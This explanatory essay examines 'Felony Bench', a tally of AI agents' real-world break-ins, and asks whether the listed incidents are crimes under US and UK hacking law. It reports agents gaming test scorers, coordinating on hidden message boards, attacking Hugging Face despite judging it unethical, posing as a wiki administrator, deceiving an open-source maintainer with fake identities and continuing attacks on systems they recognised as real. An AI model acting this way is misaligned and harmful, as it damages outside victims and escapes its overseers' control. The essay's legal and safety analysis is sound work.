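# Counting Crimes by AI Developers as a Measure of Their Conduct

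## What would a benchmark of AI developers' crimes count?

Felony Bench is a website that ranks AI companies by the number of "felonies" their AI agents have committed. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions on computers, with little human direction. A felony, in American law, is a serious crime. SacLaw's *Felony*, a glossary entry from a California law library, defines it as a crime punishable by more than one year in prison or by death. The site appeared in August 2026, soon after OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, admitted that their models had broken into other companies' computers.

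The site's maker, who posts on the social network X as Felpix, credits another X user, Sauers_, with the inspiration. The tone is joking. The page is titled "Be AI, Do Crime", and its bar chart runs from "most illegal" to "least illegal". In a note under the chart, Felpix leaves readers to decide whether a high score is good, and adds that the world may soon need a Pandemic Bench.

The benchmark includes jokes, but it also has a real table, with dates and links, and a counting rule. A company gets a point for each unique instance in which an agent affects a third party. Escaping from a sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to keep a tested agent away from outside systems, does not earn a point by itself. On 21 August 2026, the scores were as follows.

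| Company | Score | What Felpix counted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | Four acts during British government tests; account break-ins at three companies; cancelling other people's gym classes |
| OpenAI | 8 | The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at four more companies in the same episode; two acts during the British tests; one break-in from a misconfigured hacking exercise |
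| Meta | 1 | Break-in to an internal account at one company |
| Google | 0 | Nothing listed |
| Moonshot | 0 | Nothing listed |

Felpix names two cases that the rule leaves out, one involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the other involving ROME, an agent from Alibaba. A score of 0 can therefore mean either that Felpix lists nothing against a company, as with Google, or that Felpix knew of an incident and judged that it did not qualify, as with Moonshot. Alibaba's incident was also judged not to qualify, but the company does not appear in the chart.

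Readers can also switch the chart between a "Model" view and an "Evaluator" view. The scores above go to the developer, the company that trained the model. But six of the 17 points come from tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The evaluator view would presumably give those six points to AISI, lowering both leaders' scores.

All these figures need dates because they changed within days. On 21 August the site's link preview image still gave OpenAI 7, while the chart gave it 8. On 11 August, Стаценко reported in *Разработчики создали новый рейтинг ИИ по числу киберпреступлений*, on the Russian news site rb.ru, that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were in the lead with seven incidents. Those are individual models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas the table of 21 August attributes incidents only to companies. None of OpenAI's rows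 is dated after 4 August, so its eighth point probably came from a late addition or a recount of older events.

On 4 September, Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had been found communicating through public wikis. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) described how the agents had taken over an old German-language wiki as a message board and, from 26 May, had posed as one of its administrators. OpenAI had apparently known for months. By Felpix's rule, this conduct looks like at least one more point, and it was already three months old when the chart showed OpenAI level with Anthropic.

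### From incident to conviction

Felpix describes its score in four different ways. The column heading is "Felonies", the note under the chart refers to "illegal activity", the site's summary for search engines refers to "questionable decisions", and the counting rule mentions only effects on third parties. An illegal act can be a minor crime rather than a felony, or a civil wrong, for which the victim can sue but nobody can go to prison. A questionable decision can be legal, and an agent can affect a third party without doing anything illegal.

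The law has roughly a sequence of steps. The first is an incident, an event in which an AI system caused or risked harm. The next is an offence, conduct that meets every element of a crime as the law defines it, whether or not anyone is charged. For computer break-ins in the United States, the usual statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Above the Law, a legal news site, lists its elements as access to a protected computer, without authorisation, knowingly or intentionally, with a specific harmful result. A table row that reads "compromise of an internal account" describes the access and suggests it was unauthorised, but doesn't show who, if anyone, knew about it or intended it.

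The later stages of a case depend on what officials do, and an investigation may end without charges. *Felonies*, a guide for defendants from Santa Clara County Superior Court in California, lists three things that can happen after an arrest, one of which is release from jail without charges. Otherwise the case goes on to arraignment, the hearing at which the court formally presents the charges, and only some of these cases end in a conviction. Police cannot arrest a company, so for a developer the first official step would be an inquiry by prosecutors or a regulator.

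A regulator can also seek a civil penalty, a sum of money that the law imposes without a criminal conviction, and a company can settle, often without admitting anything. Both are legal outcomes, but counting them as "crimes" adds cases in which no court found that a crime took place.

Felony Bench counts reported incidents but describes them in terms that imply a stricter legal standard. Every link in its table leads to a company's own disclosure, an AISI report or a news story, and none leads to an indictment or a judgment. On that evidence, a count of charges or convictions would give all five companies a 0.

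Felpix is not the only one to mix the two vocabularies. In a public thread from early August, 0xabad1dea wrote of an OpenAI model going on an "interstate crime spree". Another participant, evacide, replied after asking lawyers whether it was clear that crimes were happening. The lawyers said "probably not" and attributed that to luck. Pixel Envy's *Who Is Legally to Blame for Autonomous A.I. Hacks?* quotes a TechCrunch report in which Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai and Zack Whittaker note that a human hacker can face criminal charges, while liability for an agent's hack is "much murkier".

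The word "felony" needs more careful justification than "violation" or "breach" would. *Farewell to the Felonry* (Ristroph, 2018), a law review article on the history of the category, argues that "felony" connotes extreme wickedness and points out that other developed democracies have formally abolished the category. A score in felonies therefore implies a moral judgement that the evidence in the table cannot yet support, and it uses a legal category that many countries do not have.

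### Four things a crime count could mean

A crime count is any score that ranks organisations by the number of offences attributed to them. Anyone building one carefully must first decide whose conduct it covers, and there are at least four candidates.

The most traditional crimes to count are offences by the company and its staff, such as a manager misleading investors or a firm falsifying its safety records. The AI model may have nothing to do with them. Felpix's table has no entry of this kind, which is a little strange for a ranking of companies by their crimes.

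Felpix counts harmful acts by agents. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that developers design agents to obey human laws, warns of agents increasingly capable of actions "that would be illegal if performed by humans". That phrase identifies an act by comparing it with what a person might do, and leaves open whether anybody has committed a crime. Moody similarly objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides the important issues. The same objection could be made to "felony" when the supposed felon is software. As one participant in 0xabad1dea's thread put it, people are criminally liable and AI is not. An agent's act may still be the company's offence if someone at the company was reckless or the company is legally responsible for what its software did, but that has to be argued separately.

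A crime count could also include crimes by users. *Welcome to the Age of AI Crime and Punishment* (Fitzgerald, 2026) introduces a magazine feature by the journalist Evan Ratliff about chatbots that helped people commit crimes, including planning a mass shooting, and agents that acted on their own. Crimes by users reach the upper rungs of the ladder because there is a human defendant. Bot Mutiny, a small site that tracks AI misconduct, summarises a federal case in which prosecutors charged three men with using AI to impersonate chief executives and lawyers in a fraud worth about $129 million. The charges are allegations, and the summary names no AI developer, so it is unclear whose score the case would raise. Such a count would also tend to grow with the number of a company's customers, regardless of what the company did to prevent their crimes.

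Lastly, there are crimes in simulations. Researchers put an agent in a mock company or network and record whether it does something that would be a crime in the real world, but there is no victim. These results are easy to confuse with real events, and a Spanish newspaper seems to have done so. Qué!'s *La IA hace trampas en cuanto puede* (2026) credits "FelonyBench" with the finding that 21 of 22 models took shortcuts in cybersecurity challenges, but Felpix's page reports no test of any model. The finding evidently comes from a staged exercise, and a reader of the article would think that FelonyBench's ranking does too.

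A company could easily do well on some of the four counts and badly on others. One with dishonest managers and well-contained agents would do badly on the first and well on the second. One with a very popular chatbot might have the most crimes by users but a clean record on the other three counts. Adding the four together would give a total that nobody could interpret.

### A benchmark and a tally

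The newspaper's mistake is understandable, since the site has "Bench" in its name. In AI research, a benchmark is a test in which researchers run several models on a fixed set of tasks under the same conditions and report the scores. *There is no free benchmark*, a July 2026 article by Guha, Zhang and colleagues about testing legal AI tools, divides the work into six choices: the task, the sample of test cases, the protocol for running the systems, the measurements, the systems to include, and how much to publish. It uses Google's Gemini model to show what goes wrong when the protocol varies. Google prompted Gemini in a nonstandard way on MMLU, a widely used benchmark, and announced that it had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4. Under the same conditions, GPT-4 scored higher.

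*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is an ordinary hacking benchmark built from 25 real software systems. It has 40 known vulnerabilities, for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. Agents have to detect, exploit or repair a flaw. On exploiting, OpenAI's Codex CLI scored 32.5% and Anthropic's Claude Code 57.5%, or 13 and 23 of the 40 vulnerabilities. The two scores are comparable because both agents faced the same problems. The exploits are technically the same sort of act as a break-in, but the researchers had set up the target systems for the test.

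Any outsider can repeat and check even a playful benchmark. SnitchBench, from 2025, tests whether a model will report its user's wrongdoing. It gives the model a way to send email and invented documents showing that a company is hiding at least 12 patient deaths in a drug trial. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI models, ran the test on one model, then changed a single line to run it on OpenAI's o4-mini. That model also sent an email, but only to an address inside the company.

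Felony Bench is a running total of real events, so nobody can re-run it. The five companies' agents had no common task or protocol, and the sample is whatever somebody found and disclosed. The measurement is a count that isn't divided by exposure, the usual term for the amount of activity in which an offence could have occurred, so 8 might be 8 in a thousand hours of agent activity or 8 in a hundred million. Felpix does well on openness, the last of the six choices, because every row has a link.

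A tally also differs from a benchmark in how it changes over time. Felpix's tagline describes the site as a benchmark that "you really don't want models to be saturated with". Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score close to the maximum, but a tally has no maximum. It can also fall only through a correction. If Anthropic had made its agents perfectly safe on 22 August, a benchmark would have shown the improvement at the next run, but Anthropic's tally would have stayed at 8.

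Tallies still have some value despite these problems. Aviation authorities count crashes, and nobody suggests using a simulator instead, but they also count flights so that they can calculate how often crashes happen.

### The case for counting

Real events have a great advantage over tests because companies cannot prepare for them in the same way. A developer cannot train a model on the answers to a break-in that nobody planned. Guha and colleagues collect examples of companies preparing for tests. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between pairs of chatbots, some developers could privately try out many versions of a model and release only the best result, and Meta entered a version that differed from the one it released to the public. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that evaded emissions tests.

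The advantage is smaller here than it first seems. Judging by Felpix's descriptions and links, 16 of the 17 points come from security tests that went wrong; the exception is the gym classes. The victims were real, but the incidents began with a company or an institute deciding to test the agents' hacking. A developer can also often keep quiet about these events, even though it cannot stage them. *taking ai labs to task on gimmicky social benchmarks is fair*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the site measures how many felonies a lab "would like to disclose" and complains that the table is missing a great many.

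The same post nonetheless defends the joke and invents companion rankings, such as ShelterBench, which scores AI models by the affordable housing they have created and gives every model a zero. Its serious point is that developers choose which numbers to publish. They announce gains in coding and promise a cure for cancer, but they don't publish a score for what their products have done to or for anyone else. By keeping such a score, even a crude one, an outsider asks the companies about effects their own benchmarks leave out.

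Crimes are also easier to understand than benchmark scores. People know what "broke into four companies" means without the several sentences needed to explain an "Exploit score of 57.5%", which must be part of why newspapers in Russia and Spain picked up a joke website within weeks. But a felony is a very coarse unit. Cancelling strangers' gym classes and breaking into Hugging Face each add one to the score. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is just as coarse. According to Above the Law, the government used it against a reporter who had borrowed a friend's HBO Go password.

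The best argument for a crime count is probably that AI companies did not write the criminal law. Whoever designs a benchmark decides what counts as failure, and Guha and colleagues expect companies that design their own benchmarks to define the tasks narrowly and pick samples that suit them. Legislatures wrote the laws against breaking into computers for everyone, long before AI agents existed. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the same body of rules when they propose law as the standard for how agents should behave.

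Criminal law was made for people, and governments are still deciding how to extend it to AI. By November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, Australia's prime minister had released 18 recommendations from a review of an incident with an OpenAI agent at Services Australia, a government agency. They include mandatory reporting and options for a new "failure to prevent" offence. If Australia adopts such an offence, a developer there could be guilty of a crime for an incident that would have been legal the year before, and its score would rise even if neither it nor its agents behaved any differently.

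## What happened in the incidents on the list?

The 17 points in the Felony Bench table come from six groups of events. All but the cancelled gym classes began as tests of how well AI models can hack, mostly in a format called capture the flag. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, on a target system, and the agent has to break in and fetch it. Testers usually turn off some of the model's safeguards because they want to know the most the model could do. In each of these tests, the agents ended up acting on computers, accounts or people outside the test.

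### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The company had found an intruder in the systems that run its live site, concluded that the intruder was an autonomous AI system, and reported the attack to law enforcement.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The other was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the prototype.

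That last figure comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another inside OpenAI's systems. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

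The agents seem to have turned to cheating because many of their tasks were broken. METR cites an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets are unintentionally impossible to attack through the specified flaw. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right flag without doing the exercise. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR judged that they went into Hugging Face more to find clues about how the scorer worked than to steal the answers. OpenAI's first disclosure, by contrast, described the models as breaking in to get test solutions.

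The agents didn't need the attack in order to cheat. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to fool, and the agents could have submitted the flags they already had. They acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

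METR had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, so there is good evidence for what the agents wrote. The percentages and the ranking of motives are less reliable, because three people could not read that much text and delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR could not rule out that these agents had misled it. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed on the questions in advance, and could remove non-public information from the report.

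Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the record of the attack contains about 17,600 agent actions over roughly four and a half days. According to a technical report OpenAI released in August, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face's live site, took full control of at least one server, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system.

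Hugging Face's customers suffered less harm. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later technical timeline in which the company reported that the agents had accessed only five datasets of customer content. The passage that skybrian reposted on a links page identifies these as solutions to hacking challenges. The number of datasets is a fair measure of the harm to customers, but not of how far the agents got. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and advise its users to change their access tokens.

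OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing before Hugging Face did. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using an earlier message board during an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They restricted the agents' access and resumed the tests on 7 July. On 17 July, after reading about the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. It linked the break-in to its agents only on 20 July, after another alert.

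OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests, and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Felony Bench gives OpenAI four more points for compromising "internal accounts at four companies" during the same attack. OpenAI's update of 28 July describes something milder. The agents found login details already exposed on the internet and used them to enter four accounts on four services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read the other two. The technical report describes two victims of this kind in detail, both of them customers of the services. One had an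 account on a storage platform that OpenAI does not name, and the other was running an application on Modal, a cloud computing company, which confirmed that its own platform was intact. "Internal accounts" is therefore wrong for at least these two, and the companies behind the services were hardly victims.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude, the company's model, could have reached the internet. They began on 23 July and by the next day had found three break-ins across six runs, the earliest from April. All three involved test environments from Irregular, an outside security-testing company. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access,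 but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

The most serious break-in happened because an invented company in the exercise had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented target and attacked the real one. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the target was real. It never stopped for that reason, and in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

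Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the public registry for the programming language Python, expecting an invented company to install it. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

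The last of the three models, an unreleased research model, could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings three days later. The two it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so the public would probably never have heard of them if Anthropic had not looked.

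Anthropic blamed the test setup more than the models' behaviour, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This explanation is fairly convincing for the research model, which stopped when it worked out where it was, but much less so for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. Anthropic also conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to in publishing its package "fall short of ideal behavior". It noted that the newest of the three models had behaved best, but warned against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

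### The British government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access, so none had to escape to get it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated networks and ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. The agents had to break into the simulated network and were supposed to use the internet only to download tools. In 10 runs, they also acted against real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

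In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files designed to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious programs. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment.

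GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were smaller. OpenAI (2026) said in its 4 August statement that the model had reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public, and had registered accounts with outside services. The model also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. The setup did not work, and OpenAI saw no evidence that any outside system had contacted the server.

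AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. They found no real-world harm from the runs, although a few actions had limited effects and harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided. The institute accepted part of the blame because it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs with the correct instructions. AISI could not yet tell when or to what extent the agents had understood that they were dealing with real people.

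Felpix counted Mythos 5's 17 actions as four points and gave OpenAI one point for each of its two actions, although the most serious attempts had failed.

### Two more tests and a gym

OpenAI's remaining point comes from a capture-the-flag test run by Irregular, which told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July. Here too, the model had been told it had no internet access, the connection was open by mistake, and the invented target had the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real site and used credentials it found to operate it. When OpenAI published its statement, Irregular had found no damage beyond the site's own data, but its audit was unfinished.

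This is so similar to what Opus 4.7 did that the two models may have attacked the same site. Neither developer names the victim, but OpenAI mentions related incidents involving other labs "from the same testing environment". If it was the same site, Felpix's table lists one victim twice.

Meta's case is the least detailed. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reported from unnamed sources that a model called Muse Spark 1.1 had entered a company's systems and changed them. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's confirmation on 5 August. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. NPR (2026) reported that Meta would not say more about what its model had done, while Irregular described the incident as the same in nature as Anthropic's. Felony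 Bench lists the incident as the compromise of one internal account, which leaves out the changes that Mann reported.

Five of the 17 points come from incidents in Irregular's environments. Anthropic received three of them, OpenAI one, and Meta one, which was its only point. All three developers would have scored lower if this one contractor's test machines had been properly cut off from the internet. The developers share responsibility for that failure, as Anthropic acknowledged when it listed checks that either it or Irregular could have made.

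In the gym case, an Australian user's assistant got past a gym's access checks and cancelled strangers' bookings. Felony Bench credits the point to Anthropic and links to a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, but not to any statement from the company. Felpix's one-line description also omits what the user had asked for. This matters because cancelling other people's bookings on request is quite different from doing it unprompted.

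### Events missing from the August table

Google had a score of 0, but around the end of September Willison linked to a report that Gemini had hacked three companies, commenting that it had "finally caught up on Felony Bench". Google confirmed the hacks, which took place in May during another Irregular test. If Felpix gave one point for each company, as with Anthropic's three, Google's score would rise to 3 and Irregular's environments would account for eight points out of 20.

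OpenAI's publications describe other incidents that could belong on the list. On 26 May, agents in a separate research run found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository on the site, and one agent set up a small application there to relay web traffic. OpenAI found no link between this and the July attack. In its July update, the company also mentioned "a few accounts" that agents had entered during other evaluations, but did not name the services or the owners.

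The takeover of the German-language wiki happened during the same period. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The wiki takeover was probably an example of this tendency, although it had an outside victim, unlike a message board inside OpenAI's systems. A current list would also need to include the Services Australia incident, which led to the government review.

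On 19 July, agents took administrator control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and may have exposed some of it to the internet. This was one of the most serious episodes, but it would not count under Felpix's rule because the only known victim was OpenAI, which is not a third party.

The table below covers the counted events and Google's.

| Event | Operator | Task | Victim | Harm |
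|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Attack test software through a specified flaw | Hugging Face and owners of five datasets | Control of servers; copied code, credentials and data; rebuilding costs |
| Four further accounts, July | OpenAI | Same test | Account holders on four services | Two accounts used in the attack or for storage, two only read |
| Opus 4.7 break-in | Anthropic, with Irregular | Capture the flag | A company with the same name as the invented target | Credentials taken; access to several hundred rows of live data |
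| Mythos 5 package | Anthropic, with Irregular | Capture the flag | A security company; 15 systems ran the package | Credentials taken and used for further access |
| Research model break-in | Anthropic, with Irregular | Capture the flag | One company | Application compromised before the model stopped |
| Mythos 5 in British tests, July | AISI | Break into a simulated network | Open-source maintainers and other people online | Deception and attempted attacks; no lasting harm found |
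| GPT-5.6 Sol in British tests, July | AISI | Break into a simulated network | Outside online services | Unauthorised use of a token; no lasting harm found |
| OpenAI model's website break-in | Irregular | Capture the flag | A real website | Site entered and operated; audit unfinished |
| Muse Spark 1.1 break-in | Meta, with Irregular | Security test | One company | Changes to internal systems |
| Gym bookings, August | A private user | Not stated by Felpix | Other gym members | Cancelled classes |
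| Gemini break-ins, May | Irregular | Security test | Three companies | Unauthorised entry |

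## Were these incidents crimes?

Most crimes require both an act and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). Someone who takes a stranger's suitcase from an airport carousel hasn't committed theft if they honestly thought it was theirs. A guilty mind can take several forms. People act intentionally when they want the result, knowingly when they are aware of what they are doing, recklessly when they see a serious risk and take it anyway, and negligently when they miss a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. A single offence can require intention for one element and only recklessness for another.

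The acts behind the Felony Bench table are mostly well documented, but it is much less clear that any person had the state of mind the law requires.

### The American hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), found in the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, contains several offences. Most of those that could fit these incidents require, among other things, that a person intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation.

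The definition of "protected computer" covers any computer "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication", including some outside the United States. In practice, that means almost anything connected to the internet, so this element is unlikely to be hard to prove in any of the cases.

Authorisation is harder to judge. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had sold information from a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a bad purpose does not turn permitted access into a crime. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), a law firm newsletter, describes the resulting test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that someone either may enter that part of the system or may not. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western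 states, held that collecting publicly available data does not count as access without authorisation. A password is therefore a gate and a public web page has none, but many computers fall somewhere in between.

Unauthorised access by itself is usually a misdemeanour, a less serious crime punishable by up to one year in prison. It becomes a felony only if a further condition is met.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | When a first offence is a felony |
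|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation, and information obtained through it | The purpose was commercial advantage or private financial gain, the access furthered another crime or civil wrong, or the information was worth more than $5,000 |
| Sending damaging code, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program or command, and intentionally causing damage | It caused a listed harm, such as losses of $5,000 within a year or damage to ten computers |
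| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation, and recklessness about the damage | It caused one of the same listed harms |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation, with damage and loss as a result | Never, unless the offender has an earlier conviction under the CFAA |

"Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to a break-in, so hiring forensic specialists for a few days can bring a victim's loss to $5,000. "Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, so copying a file may not count as damage.

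### How five of the incidents fit

The intrusion at Hugging Face is the strongest candidate for a crime. If an OpenAI employee had broken in by hand with the same stolen credentials, copied the same code and caused the same repair costs, prosecutors would have little trouble showing access, lack of authorisation and one of the felony conditions. But the element of intentional access by a person is missing, because nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face and no evidence has come out that any employee knew about the attack while it was happening.

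OpenAI's point for the Modal customer is weaker. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Reuters in a statement reproduced by Willison that the customer had published an address that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes without logging in. A prosecutor could argue that the lack of a login did not amount to permission, and that running programs on somebody's machine goes well beyond reading a public page, which is all that *hiQ* concerned. A defence lawyer would answer that nothing restricted access. So authorisation is uncertain here, as well as intent. The felony condition is also doubtful, because the most likely one is that the access furthered another crime, and that depends on whether the attack on Hugging Face was a crime.

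The case for a crime is even weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol's exposed server in the British tests. Opening up a server, even one that holds attack code, is not entering someone else's computer, so it does not meet the CFAA's access element, regardless of anyone's state of mind.

Claude Opus 4.7's break-in at a real company is more complicated, although the act is clear. Suppose Anthropic had hired a human security tester for the same exercise and told them that every system they could reach was part of it. A tester who attacked the real website by mistake would probably have a good defence, at least until they realised what they were doing. Opus 4.7 did realise and carried on, though in two of its four runs it explained the discovery away. Even for a human, whether this was a crime would depend on the run and the moment within it. Nobody at Anthropic knew about any of it until the July review.

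Fifteen real systems ran Claude Mythos 5's malicious Python package, which would pass the threshold of ten computers if the package damaged each of them. But the reported harm was the theft of one company's credentials, and it is debatable whether code that copies secrets impairs the "integrity" of a system. The company had also chosen to install the package, because its business is scanning new packages for malware. It had not agreed to let anyone use its credentials afterwards, so the later access is a better basis for a charge than the package itself, though again there is no sign that a person intended it.

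### The tests in Britain

AISI ran its tests in Britain, where the main hacking law is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Under section 1, a person commits an offence if they cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. AISI's staff intended their agents to break into a network, but it was a simulated one that they were entitled to attack.

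That makes a section 1 case against the staff very weak, even where an agent succeeded. According to Willison's summary, when a suspicious member of the public tested the malicious code from Mythos 5, the agent briefly had access to that person's sandbox. This access was probably unauthorised, but nobody at AISI intended it.

*OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, considers how the Act would apply to a similar attack in Britain. It suggests there may be a gap in the law for people who negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause this kind of harm. Section 3 of the Act partly fills that gap by covering people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but only if they know that what they are doing to it is unauthorised. The American counterpart also allows for carelessness about the damage but not about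 the intrusion.

### The Morris worm

On 3 August the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the attack differed from the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab". The worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer in 1988, infected about 10% of the machines on the internet, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*. Robert Morris, the Cornell graduate student who wrote the worm, became the first person a jury convicted under the CFAA.

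In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld Morris's conviction for releasing a computer worm. He had designed the worm to get into computers where he had no account, by guessing passwords and exploiting bugs, but he hadn't expected it to copy itself so fast that machines would crash. He argued that prosecutors needed to prove that he meant to cause the harm as well as to enter the computers. The judges disagreed because, under the law's wording at the time, "intentionally" applied to the access and not to the damage that followed.

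The comparison with Morris helps OpenAI. Morris released his worm on purpose, from a computer at MIT so that nobody would trace it to Cornell. He intended the entry but not the damage, whereas OpenAI can say that even the entry was an accident. A commenter on Schneier's post similarly wrote that prosecutors had been able to prove Morris's intent, and that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

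Schneier also asks readers to imagine that the model had been Chinese, and predicts an international crisis. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute a similar question, about a foreign state that carried out the same break-in intentionally. Chaudhry thought that would probably violate the CFAA. That is surely right, but the real case lacks the intention that KQED's version assumes. Schneier's version is a fair complaint about double standards, but it doesn't show that the American company broke the law.

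### Could knowing the risk amount to intent?

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, argues that OpenAI's choices before the attack could plausibly support a case under the reckless damage offence. It points out that the company took a model that was very good at hacking, set it to exploit vulnerabilities, turned down its safeguards and left it one link to the outside world.

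This offence requires both intentional access and recklessness about the damage. A prosecutor who proved that OpenAI had been extremely reckless would still have to prove that it intended the access. As the software developer seldo writes in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, "There's no such thing as negligently hacking someone." The precedents in the Ballard Spahr alert, *Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche*, have the same limitation because both involved intentional access. In *Bowen*, Porsche deliberately sent vehicles a software update that caused unintended damage.

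Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's advisory, turns to the doctrine of wilful blindness for the guilty mind. Under this doctrine, courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that the defendant must believe the fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness is not enough. The doctrine also establishes only knowledge, while the CFAA requires intentional access. In 1986, Congress deliberately replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the offence of obtaining information.

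Still, what a company knew could matter a great deal. Alston & Bird think it would be hard to prove intent when an agent does something nobody anticipated, but they assume there were no earlier incidents. Ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis. Both apply to OpenAI, which had turned down the safeguards and had resumed the tests after the agents took over an internal service on 4 July.

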